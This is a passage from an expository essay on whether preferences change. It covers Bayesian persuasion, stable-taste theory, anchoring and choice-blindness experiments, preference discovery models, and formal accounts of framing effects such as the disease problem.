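Suppose the girl who came to want to see a kingfisher thinks her chance of seeing one is 0.6 on a river holiday and 0.1 at the seaside. Over the summer, the desirability of seeing one rises by 10 points relative to not seeing one. The river holiday then gains 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5 points relative to the seaside, so if it was 3 points behind, it is now 2 ahead. Her derived preference between the holidays has changed because a fundamental preference changed. Describing the judge who keeps her probability of 0.3 but convicts on weaker evidence also requires this third model.

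The formula describes how a change of taste spreads to other preferences, but not why the change happened. It also doesn't cover a girl who had never heard of kingfishers, because it only redistributes desirability among possibilities she already had in mind. Sometimes it doesn't even settle how the change spreads. Grüne-Yanoff imagines someone who prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. At least three new rankings would fit, and the model doesn't determine which one results. He also cites Bradley's result that any change of attitudes counts as generalised conditioning on some way of dividing up the possibilities. Unless a researcher fixes that division in advance, the model is compatible with every possible change.

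### The case that fundamental preferences change

A model that allows for changes of taste does not show that they occur. Strohmaier and Messerli begin by arguing that people must have some fundamental preferences. If every preference rested on another, the chain would be either infinite, and so too long for a finite brain to store, or circular. Suppose a woman prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. She has not justified either preference.

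They then argue that information can change a fundamental preference without giving a reason for the change. A sociable person learns from a letter that someone they loved has died, and loses all interest in company. The letter informed them and caused the change, but it gave them no reason to think parties were worse than they had thought. A message can therefore be a good signal about the world and also change the receiver's preferences, so showing that it carried information does not show that it worked only through belief.

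They argue against Stigler and Becker that heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if none of them changed. Growing up and pregnancy might change them too. Stigler and Becker never explain why such events should leave tastes unchanged. This argument has little force for economists who regard preferences as summaries of choices rather than mental states. Even someone who accepts that preferences are brain states could reply that an addict's "euphoria capital" must be in the brain too. Evidence that a drug alters the brain therefore does not by itself show whether it has altered what the addict wants or only how much of it he gets from each dose.

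In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List describe cases where learning seems to be the wrong explanation. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A racist gives up his racism after bonding with a neighbour. They add that people can stop caring about a feature as well as start, whereas learning only adds information. For example, a poor person who becomes rich may no longer care about things that matter to the poor while remembering everything about them. Two of these cases have other possible explanations. The racist may well have learned something about his neighbour, and Stigler and Becker would point out that the newly rich person's income has changed. The crash survivor's change is harder to explain as learning, since he presumably already knew that he would die one day and that charities needed money.

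### Putting her taste into the state

The state can include facts about the receiver as well as the world, which is a better defense of the Bayesian model than the appeal to fancied knowledge. If she does not know how much she would enjoy something, a message about that is ordinary evidence. Her utility function can stay fixed if her taste is one of its inputs.

Suppose the girl has to choose between a week of birdwatching and a week of swimming. Swimming is worth 4 to her. Birdwatching is worth 10 if she would love it and 0 if she would not, and she thinks the chance that she would love it is 0.2. Its expected value is 2, so she plans to swim. Her aunt then takes her birdwatching for a morning. A child who would love birdwatching always enjoys such a morning, and a child who would not love it still enjoys the morning one time in four. The chance that the girl enjoys it is therefore 0.2 +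 (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4. If she does, her probability of loving birdwatching rises to 0.5 and its expected value to 5, so she switches. If she does not, she goes swimming as planned. Her expected utility is (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 4) = 4.4 with the morning out, compared with 4 without it.

This looks like a new taste to her parents, but in the model she has learned about a taste she already had. Everything that holds for the judge and the forensic test therefore holds for her too, including the guarantee that she is no worse off on average.

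Her change of taste can be treated as a change of belief only if her taste is a fact that exists before the message does. That might be true if children differ in how they respond to birds and a morning out reveals which kind she is, but not if a summer of her aunt's talk produces the taste. A defender could say that she was always disposed to love birds after such a summer, and that she discovers this disposition. But if everyone already knows that all children have it, there is nothing to discover, and the summer still changes what she wants. The model therefore needs to represent the talk's effect on her utility separately from what it tells her. There may also be no settled fact about her taste, if people work out many of their preferences only when they have to choose.

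She also needs a prior probability of enjoying the activity, and someone who has never thought of it has none for a message to update. Strohmaier and Messerli describe how Bradley deals with new awareness, which is roughly to keep a person's old attitudes the same among the old possibilities. This leaves open what she should expect of the new one. Dietrich and List, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, raise an objection that applies even when people have thought of the activity. They object that treating every change of preference as information would require people to have beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of possibilities, which does not seem psychologically plausible.

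Finally, her possible later beliefs about her taste, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior. In the example above, her prior is 0.2 and she needs a probability of 0.4 to choose birdwatching. An aunt who only wanted company, and who could design the morning as freely as the prosecutor designs his test, could therefore bring about that choice at most 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 50% of the time. If nine in ten children with this prior came home wanting to watch birds, they could not all have been learning correctly about tastes they already had. For the same reason, learning cannot explain a change of taste that a person is certain will happen. A woman who refuses a first cigarette because she knows she would soon crave more already foresees the change in what she will want, so the change would not come from learning about her taste.

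Treating taste as part of the state also makes the theory harder to test. Utility then depends on the state by construction, so the identification problem returns.

### Could anything count against stable tastes?

An article in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". In their terms, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and now likes vanilla has the same tastes but different consumption capital, and nobody can observe the supposedly unchanged tastes.

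Stigler and Becker concede much of this in advance. They say that their thesis cannot be directly proved and that anyone could list phenomena it cannot yet explain. They also call it trivial in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible. They want it judged by whether it produces more useful results than the alternative. They argue that an economist who can appeal to a change of taste can explain anything, whereas one who is limited to prices and incomes has to respect the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

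Their particular models do make predictions that could prove false. The model of addiction implies that users of harmful drugs respond little to price, so a tax mostly takes money from them and does little to reduce use. If heavy users turned out to cut back sharply when the price rose, that would count against the model but not against the general thesis, because a defender could propose some other commodity. Contrary evidence on advertising could also be explained away, since Stigler and Becker admit that their result might fail if firms in more competitive markets found it harder to set their products apart.

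Data on purchases cannot easily settle the matter either. The usual test looks for choices that no single utility function could produce, such as a household buying one basket of goods when it could afford a second, and later buying the second when it could afford the first. *An Application of a Dynamic Cost-of-Living Index to the Evaluation of Changes* used a test based on observed choices and found some support for the view that tastes changed in the 1960s. In *Prices versus Preferences* (2014), Adams, Blundell and colleagues ask a more useful question: how small a change of taste could explain what people bought? They use their method to separate the effects of rising prices and changing tastes on the fall in tobacco consumption. But all these tests concern tastes for things that shops sell, which Stigler and Becker never claimed were stable. They could attribute any change in those tastes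 to a change in g.

The thesis has done fairly well in economics by its proponents' own standard of usefulness. Strohmaier and Messerli reject it but still recommend looking first for explanations that keep tastes stable, since it is easy to invent a change of taste for every puzzle. They add that in 1977 no model of changing preferences was as rigorous as the models with stable ones, and that models of changing preferences are still underdeveloped.

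It is less useful for working out what a message did to the person who received it. In the scent example, g could double because the woman read an honest test, believed a lie, or practised until she could tell scents apart. She buys 4 bottles in each case, but only the first case is Bayesian persuasion.

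## Do people have settled preferences to begin with?

Many psychologists doubt that people have settled preferences about a good share of everyday choices, though people who argue about whether tastes change assume that they do. These psychologists think people often have no stored ranking to consult, so they work out an answer when asked. This answer is called a constructed preference, and it depends partly on how the question is put. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who did much of the early work, collected the evidence in a 2006 book, *The Construction of Preference*. If they are right, a message may sometimes create a preference rather than change an existing one.

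### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A safe bet pays £10 with probability 0.9, and a long shot pays £36 with probability 0.25. Each is worth £9 on average. Many people offered a pair like this choose the safe bet but name a higher selling price for the long shot.

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at £8 and the long shot at £11. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. A trader could sell her the long shot for £11, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for £8, leaving her with no bet and £3 less than she started with.

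Lichtenstein and Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. Of their 173 subjects, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The two psychologists later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with better incentives and controls, but it persisted.

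Beliefs cannot easily explain the reversal, because the subjects see the same odds and prizes in both tasks. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price, since both are sums of money, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

Perhaps the woman really does prefer the safe bet and is just bad at pricing. James Cox and Grether found some support for this in 1996. Their subjects priced bets in repeated auctions with immediate feedback, and after five rounds their bids were mostly in line with their choices. However, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec point out in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that the bidders adjusted to the market price, which reflected other people's bids, so they may have been copying each other as much as learning what they wanted.

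### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. A number that comes before a judgement in this way is called an anchor.

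| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students with the highest numbers offered 2 to 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which wine was better without knowing how much either was worth to them.

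The explanation in *Coherent Arbitrariness* is that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she has to decide whether to pay $25, her range does not determine her answer, but she decides anyway. She then remembers her decision and stays consistent with it. If she said yes, then to be consistent she must value the rare wine at more than $25 too.

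The students may not have known enough about the products, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. In one of them, 132 people listened to a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another said whether they would for 50 cents, and a control group got no such question. Over nine trials, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents after the low anchor, 44 cents with no anchor and 60 cents after the high one. All three groups asked for more money for longer tones, in stable proportions, and the gap between the groups did not close with practice. An economist who saw only how each person responded to the length of the tone might well conclude that they had a fixed dislike of noise and a fixed value for money.

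The subjects might have taken the anchor as information, for example about a risk to their hearing. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used social security numbers again, with tones ten times as long. People with below-median numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with above-median numbers for $5.76. In another experiment, 44 people priced three different sounds after anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so their order would not matter to a Bayesian who took them as evidence. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10.

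The anchors had less effect on how people felt about the noise itself. When subjects ranked the tone against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their anchor made no detectable difference. It also had no clear effect on whether they would rather hear the sound or have a finger squeezed in a vice. But anchors did matter in a last experiment that didn't involve money, where people chose between a tone and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. They would put up with 82 seconds of the tone to avoid the drink if an earlier question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes. People seem to settle one particular trade-off when they answer the first question, then stay consistent with it over a fairly narrow range of similar choices.

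### Attempts to repeat the anchoring results

The business students' results come from only about 11 people in each fifth. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof ran a much larger test, with 316 people in Amsterdam, in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020). Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The fifth with the highest rolls named €6.74 on average and the fifth with the lowest named €6.29, a ratio of 1.07. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest acceptable price by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from a 10-cent fall to a 14-cent rise.

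Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because most people know roughly what they think of a bottle of wine, and because nobody who has just rolled a die can mistake the result for information. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues also found no anchoring of valuations in a 2012 study. In 2014 Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. *Not all anchors are created equal* (2013) reports effects on familiar consumer products only when the researchers presented the number as a plausible price.

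A recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect stays large after correction for extensive publication bias. But this average covers numerical judgements of all kinds, including estimates of facts, and the results vary far more than chance would explain. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when subjects had incentives, and both conditions applied to the business students and the Amsterdam wine study. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* similarly reports that anchoring is robust in classic tasks but that results for preferences have been inconsistent.

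So a random number probably does not usually triple what people will pay for ordinary goods. There is better evidence for an effect when the number could be a real price, but then the number is also information about what the good is worth, so a Bayesian might respond to it too. The case for constructed preferences is stronger if it rests on preference reversals, where subjects get no new information.

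### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. The subjects noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to something that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it when people chose jam and tea in a supermarket and when they answered a survey on moral questions.

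Failing to notice a swap might show only that people pay little attention to strangers' faces. The follow-up studies are more relevant because they tested whether preferences changed. In 2014 Johansson's group had people choose between the same faces again, and those who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose it the second time. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to political questions. The participants' attitudes shifted towards the altered answers, and some of the shift lasted at least a week.

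These people may have created a preference by arguing for it, or they may have treated the photograph as evidence about themselves. Someone who trusts the experimenter and does not clearly remember her choice has good reason to think she liked the face in her hand. In the second case, she updates sensibly on false evidence. The sender in a Bayesian persuasion model could not do this to her, because he cannot falsify the result of a test.

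### The discovered preference hypothesis

Plott tried to get rid of preference reversals in 1979 and failed. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which could accommodate them. It holds that people have stable preferences but do not know them at first, and find them through practice, incentives and feedback. If so, inexperience would explain the odd choices people make in psychologists' laboratories.

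The hypothesis predicts that anomalies should fade with the right kind of experience, and several do. People typically ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. At a sports-card show, John List gave people one of two collectables and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have swapped if they had no attachment to the one they were given. Nearly half of the dealers swapped, but less than a quarter of ordinary collectors did. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) also cites an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that expected utility theory rules out. Repeating the choices reduced the violations only when people saw the outcomes of their gambles.

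These findings are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem. Delaney and colleagues distinguish learning one's own tastes from learning how the world works. A dealer may have learned that swapping is usually harmless without learning anything about which collectable he likes. Similarly, in experiments where the experimenter sets what a good is worth to each subject, the subjects' bids converge on that value, which shows only that people can learn to bid well when they already know what they want.

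When people who trade together converge, they may all be discovering the same thing or just settling on a common price. Convergence is therefore also ambiguous unless groups with different starting points end up in the same place. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other for payment to listen to the tone. Bids within each group drew closer over nine rounds, but the average payment for a sound was 8 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in groups with a $1 anchor, and the two sets of groups did not converge on each other. Ioannidis and colleagues likewise found that valuations of the wine became more alike within trading groups, especially in the larger market.

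### How a person can fail to discover what she likes

Delaney and colleagues turned Plott's idea into a formal model. A consumer, Alice, has the utility function

u(x | B) = v₁(x₁ | β₁) + … + v_N(x_N | β_N),

where xᵢ is how much she consumes of good i, βᵢ describes her taste for it and B is the full list of her tastes. The function never changes, but at time t she has only estimates Bᵗ and chooses whatever is best according to them. She corrects her estimate for a good once she has consumed it enough times to identify her taste. She never voluntarily consumes anything she expects to dislike. Her loss at time t is the utility of the best bundle she could afford minus the true utility of the one she chose.

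In one of their examples, Alice is wrong about which fruits she likes. Suppose she expects 4 units of utility from an apple, 3 from an orange and −1 from a banana, but would actually get −2, 3 and 5. If she can have one fruit a day, she eats an apple on the first day and regrets it. From then on she eats oranges and never tries a banana, which would give her 2 more units a day. Anyone watching sees her switch once and then choose consistently, and may conclude that she is getting what she wants.

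In the model, she eventually learns her taste for everything she was initially willing to try. But she is certain to stop losing utility in the end only if she really would dislike everything she initially expected to dislike. Experience corrects her optimistic mistakes, because they lead her to try things, but it doesn't correct her pessimistic ones. If she knows that her estimates are guesses, she may try a banana just to find out whether she likes it. She has less reason to do so if bananas are rare or she doesn't expect to live long. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) adds impatience and risk aversion as obstacles to discovering preferences.

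Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig also tested these ideas in an online experiment with 646 people, reported in another paper titled *Preference Discovery* (2019). Participants spent a budget on fictional fruits, each with a fixed value in points, and on "bread", which was always worth 65 points. They began with a noisy guess at each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying a unit. After 20 rounds they had tried about 87% of the goods, and 58% of participants had tried every fruit that was worth more than bread. About a third had tried everything that initially looked better than bread but had still missed something that really was better. By then, participants underestimated the goods they had not tried by about 15 points on average.

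The study shows that people stop exploring too early even when their tastes are fixed, so stable choices are poor evidence that someone has found out what she likes. It cannot show that people have fixed tastes in real life, because the experimenters assigned the tastes.

Someone else may also control what Alice gets to try. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a provider who chooses which bundles of goods a consumer experiences. Her tastes are fixed, and she estimates them from how much she enjoys each bundle. Suppose she gets 4 units of enjoyment from a measure of action in a film and 2 from a measure of romance, but believes the reverse. She expects 6 units from a film with one measure of each, and on average she gets 6. She can watch such films for years without discovering her mistake, whereas a pure action film would probably surprise her.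 A streaming service that profits from her belief that she prefers romance has a reason not to show her a pure action film.

This provider resembles a Bayesian sender, except that he designs experiences rather than tests. Della Lena and colleagues show that learning from bundled experiences can produce the shifting and locally inconsistent valuations that psychologists attribute to the construction of preferences, so these patterns do not prove that people lack settled tastes. But the model would not explain an effect of social security numbers, because they do not change what anyone has experienced.

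### Where a fixed utility function is a good description

According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take the middle position that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to something. Preferences look most like stored ones when the options are familiar or one is plainly better. People in the anchoring studies wanted the better wine and the shorter noise whatever their anchor. The driver who wants to get home early is a similar case, and the standard model of persuasion describes her well.

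Discovery better describes how people learn their tastes in foods, music and other things they can sample often and judge quickly. The model can then treat a person's taste as part of the unknown state, as with the girl's morning of birdwatching, but it has to include who chooses the samples. This does not extend to acquired tastes, which Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish from preference discovery. They also distinguish discovery from habit, which can change someone's motivation without changing her preferences.

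The idea that people construct their preferences is most plausible for unfamiliar trade-offs, such as how much money would make up for ten minutes of noise. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. Choices about houses, careers and marriages are harder to classify. Delaney and colleagues treat them as cases of undiscovered preference, but few people buy enough houses to show whether their choices would settle, so it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a preference is undiscovered or doesn't exist. The difference matters to an adviser, who can be right about what someone prefers only if the preference already exists.

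A utility function has to rank every pair of options. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that anyone has a definite preference between every two films on a streaming service, and they count forming a missing preference as a change of preference. A sender can exploit missing preferences. Suppose the judge has not settled on a threshold for conviction and could accept anything from 0.4 to 0.6. To be sure of convincing her wherever she settles, the prosecutor must raise her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.6, which he can do at most 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50% of the time. If he can first ask a question that leads her to settle on 0.4, he can get convictions in 75% of cases. The standard model does not let the sender choose to ask such a question.

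## Why do two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices?

A question that leads the judge to settle on a lower threshold gives her no evidence about the defendant. The wording of a choice can also change what people choose without adding any facts. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the sure programme.

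Another 155 students read the same story with different wording. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

If 200 out of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options. Description invariance is the principle that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman apply it to descriptions that the person choosing, and not only the experimenter, would consider equivalent on reflection.

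Under the principle, a cautious person can choose the sure programme in both versions and a bolder person can choose the gamble in both, but nobody should switch. Each student saw only one version, so nobody could be observed switching. But if the two groups were alike, about the same share of each should have chosen the sure programme. The share fell from 72% to 22%, so at least half of people like these students would choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

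*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. When shown their conflicting answers, people were typically puzzled. They still wanted the sure programme in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### How large the effect is

Later studies have mostly found the same effect, but smaller. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 similar experiments and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries, both of which found the effect. In a replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), 1,697 American adults made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

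| | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of over 40 studies (1999) | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

In autumn 2020, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans how their state should relax its COVID rules. He found a gap of only about 5 points between the two descriptions, which was not statistically significant. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that he compared showed a substantial effect. In his own sample, people who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. His result is therefore weak evidence that framing matters less when people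 take a choice seriously.

The last row of the table tests an explanation in which the choices don't violate invariance. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Similarly, "400 people will die" might mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should switch, because the frame would have changed her beliefs about the outcomes.

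DeKay therefore gave some participants complete descriptions, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The gap fell by more than half but did not disappear. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions. In DeKay's best-fitting account, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", whereas "400 people will die" has its full effect. He devised it after registering his plan for the study, although it also fitted the data from an earlier experiment.

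### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman explained the different choices with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life matters less the further the total is from that point. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so the dead count as losses.

Kühberger gives a standard form of the value function, with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Applied to lives, this gives

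saved: 200^0.88 ≈ 106, against (1/3) × 600^0.88 ≈ 93;

die: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439, against −2.25 × (2/3) × 600^0.88 ≈ −418.

The sure programme scores higher in the first version and the gamble in the second. This reversal comes from the curve. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count for more than equal gains. It multiplies both sides of the second comparison, so it doesn't affect which option scores higher.

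In this explanation, the frame affects utility. Readers of both versions accept the same probabilities and number of deaths, but they value those deaths differently depending on the reference point. In prospect theory, people can also weight probabilities unevenly, which strengthens the effect. But as DeKay points out, the theory does not specify how people value a phrase like "400 people will not be saved". It also does not cover framing effects without risk. For example, people respond better to beef described as 80% lean than to beef described as 20% fat.

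### A choice for every menu and frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give a framework for any kind of frame. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot. Their choice function c(A, f) specifies what a person picks from a menu of options A under a frame f. The disease problem has one menu and two frames, with a different choice under each.

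Salant and Rubinstein ask when an observer who sees a person's choices but not the frames could describe those choices by a single ranking. Frames that can work in any way can produce any pattern of choices, so Salant and Rubinstein assume that each frame brings to mind an ordering of the options and that the person picks the option it ranks highest. They also assume that if she chooses x from menu A under some frame and from menu B under some, possibly different, frame, there is a frame under which she chooses x from the two menus combined.

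Option x beats option y if she chooses x over y in every frame. Under these assumptions, she sometimes picks an option from a menu exactly when nothing else on the menu beats it. This ranking is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. A complete ranking, possibly with ties, requires a stronger condition. If she sometimes chooses x from menu A and sometimes chooses y from menu B, and y is also in A, she must sometimes choose x from the combined menu.

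Suppose an employee values three pension plans, X, Y and Z, at 1, 2 and 3, and adds 1.5 to whichever is the default. Between X and Y, she takes X when it is the default, by 2.5 to 2. Between Y and Z, she takes Y when it is the default, by 3.5 to 3. But she never takes X when all three are offered, because even as the default it scores 2.5 and Z scores at least 3. The stronger condition fails, and only her preference for Z over X holds in every frame. An observer who cannot see the defaults learns nothing else about her ranking, although she has a complete one.

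The framework does not specify whether a frame changes beliefs or utility. The employee might keep the default because she takes it as advice from her employer, or because she dislikes filling in forms. Salant and Rubinstein also say that a ranking found this way need not measure her well-being.

### Frames that change probabilities

In *Framing Contingencies*, the economists Ahn and Ergin (2007) model a frame that changes only beliefs. The frame is the way a description divides up what might happen. For example, two health insurance policies might have the same cover, but one lists "surgery" and the other lists "laminotomy" (a back operation) and "other surgeries". A customer who has never thought about laminotomies may pay more for the second policy.

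Formally, the person has a separate set of preferences for each partition, meaning each way of dividing the possibilities into a list of events. Ahn and Ergin identify the conditions under which she behaves as if she attached a fixed weight ν(E) to each event E and judged its probability to be

ν(Eᵢ) / Σ ν(Eⱼ),

where the sum covers all the events listed. She then maximises expected utility with these probabilities and a utility function that is the same under every description. If the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole, the description makes no difference.

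Suppose she gives "surgery" a weight of 2 and "no surgery" a weight of 6, so she puts the chance of surgery at 25%. If a longer list splits "surgery" into "laminotomy", with a weight of 1, and "other surgeries", with a weight of 2, her total for surgery rises to 3 out of 9, or 33%. If she cares only about the average payout, a policy that pays £3,000 for any operation is worth £750 to her under the short list and £1,000 under the longer one. Her probability rises every time she sees the longer list, which violates Bayes plausibility.

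The mathematician d'Alembert made a mistake of this kind. He argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin is 2/3, because a head might come on the first toss, on the second, or not at all. He gave these three cases equal weight, but the first contains two of the four equally likely sequences, so the correct answer is 3/4.

A longer list might change people's choices partly by reminding them of something they had overlooked, but descriptions can also matter when people have overlooked nothing. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment in which people judged how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers depended on whether the experimenters had prompted them to think of the other six days as one group or as separate days, even though everyone already knew what those days were.

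This model does not fit the disease problem, because both versions state the same probabilities for the same events. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends the approach to descriptions that also divide up the outcomes differently. In Dietrich's model, both probabilities and utilities can change, but only within limits. If a new description leaves some outcomes as they were, their utilities can only be rescaled. Preferences among gambles on those outcomes therefore stay the same as long as the probabilities do.

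### Descriptions that the chooser does not see as equivalent

Ahn and Ergin assume a set of possible states that any description divides up. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start from the sentences people use to describe a problem, without assuming a set of states. A "test" is a statement that may be true or false, and the person has preferences over instructions of the form "if this test is true, do a, otherwise do b". If her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, she can be described as maximising expected utility for some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states and outcomes are her own and may differ from the ones an economist would write down.

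They apply this to a well-known experiment on treatments for lung cancer. One group read that 90 out of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. A second group read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

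In the model, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate statements. If a person's picture of the world lacks the rule that one is true exactly when the other is, she can prefer surgery after hearing the first and radiation after hearing the second without violating any of the model's conditions. If she adds that rule, she must choose the same treatment both times. The frame therefore affects which possibilities she thinks the words describe. This is closer to a change in belief than in utility, though the belief is more about what the sentences mean than about what happens to patients.

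This explanation works for complicated descriptions, because people can easily miss that they are equivalent. It works less well for the lung cancer study, since most adults know that 10 deaths in 100 means 90 survivors, and Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. It also does not explain why Kahneman and Tversky's respondents still wanted to give both answers after seeing that they conflicted. Blume and colleagues themselves cite a proof that, when the states can be chosen freely, almost any orderly set of preferences fits expected utility on some set of them. The theory therefore predicts little until someone specifies what the states mean.

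### Labels that add to an option's appeal

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies frames in which a seller labels particular products, for example with a "best-seller" banner. The products stay the same, and only the set F of labelled ones varies. A shopper values product x at u(x) without a label and at u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative. She buys the product she values most.

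For a single shopper, the model implies only that removing labels from products she did not choose never changes her choice. She violates this condition if she buys a lamp when only the desk has a label, but a chair when nothing does. In the first case, she chose the unlabelled lamp over the unlabelled chair. Removing the desk's label can only make the desk less attractive, so she should still buy the lamp.

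A shop usually knows only what share of its customers bought each product. The random utility version of the model allows u and v to differ between customers. Suppose 70% buy product a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. The model rules out these shares, even though a loses customers with each added label. Labelling b alone draws 25% of all customers away from a, and so does labelling c alone. A customer who leaves a when both have labels must prefer labelled b or labelled c to it, so she would also have left when that product alone had a label. The two labels together can therefore draw away at most 50% of customers, so at least 20% should still buy a.

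In this model, the frame formally acts on utility. But Cheung and Masatlioglu say that shoppers may take an endorsement as relevant to their preferences, in which case v(x) could represent a belief about quality. We could not distinguish a change in utility from a change in belief using purchases alone, for the same reason that we could not using the judge's verdicts. Information could also explain the figures that the model rules out. If both rivals carry a "recommended" label, shoppers may conclude that someone considered product a and passed it over. The missing label would then lower a's value, which the model does not allow.

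### What a speaker's wording gives away

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie apply this idea to framing in general. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), they argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random, and a listener who knows how people usually talk can learn from the choice.

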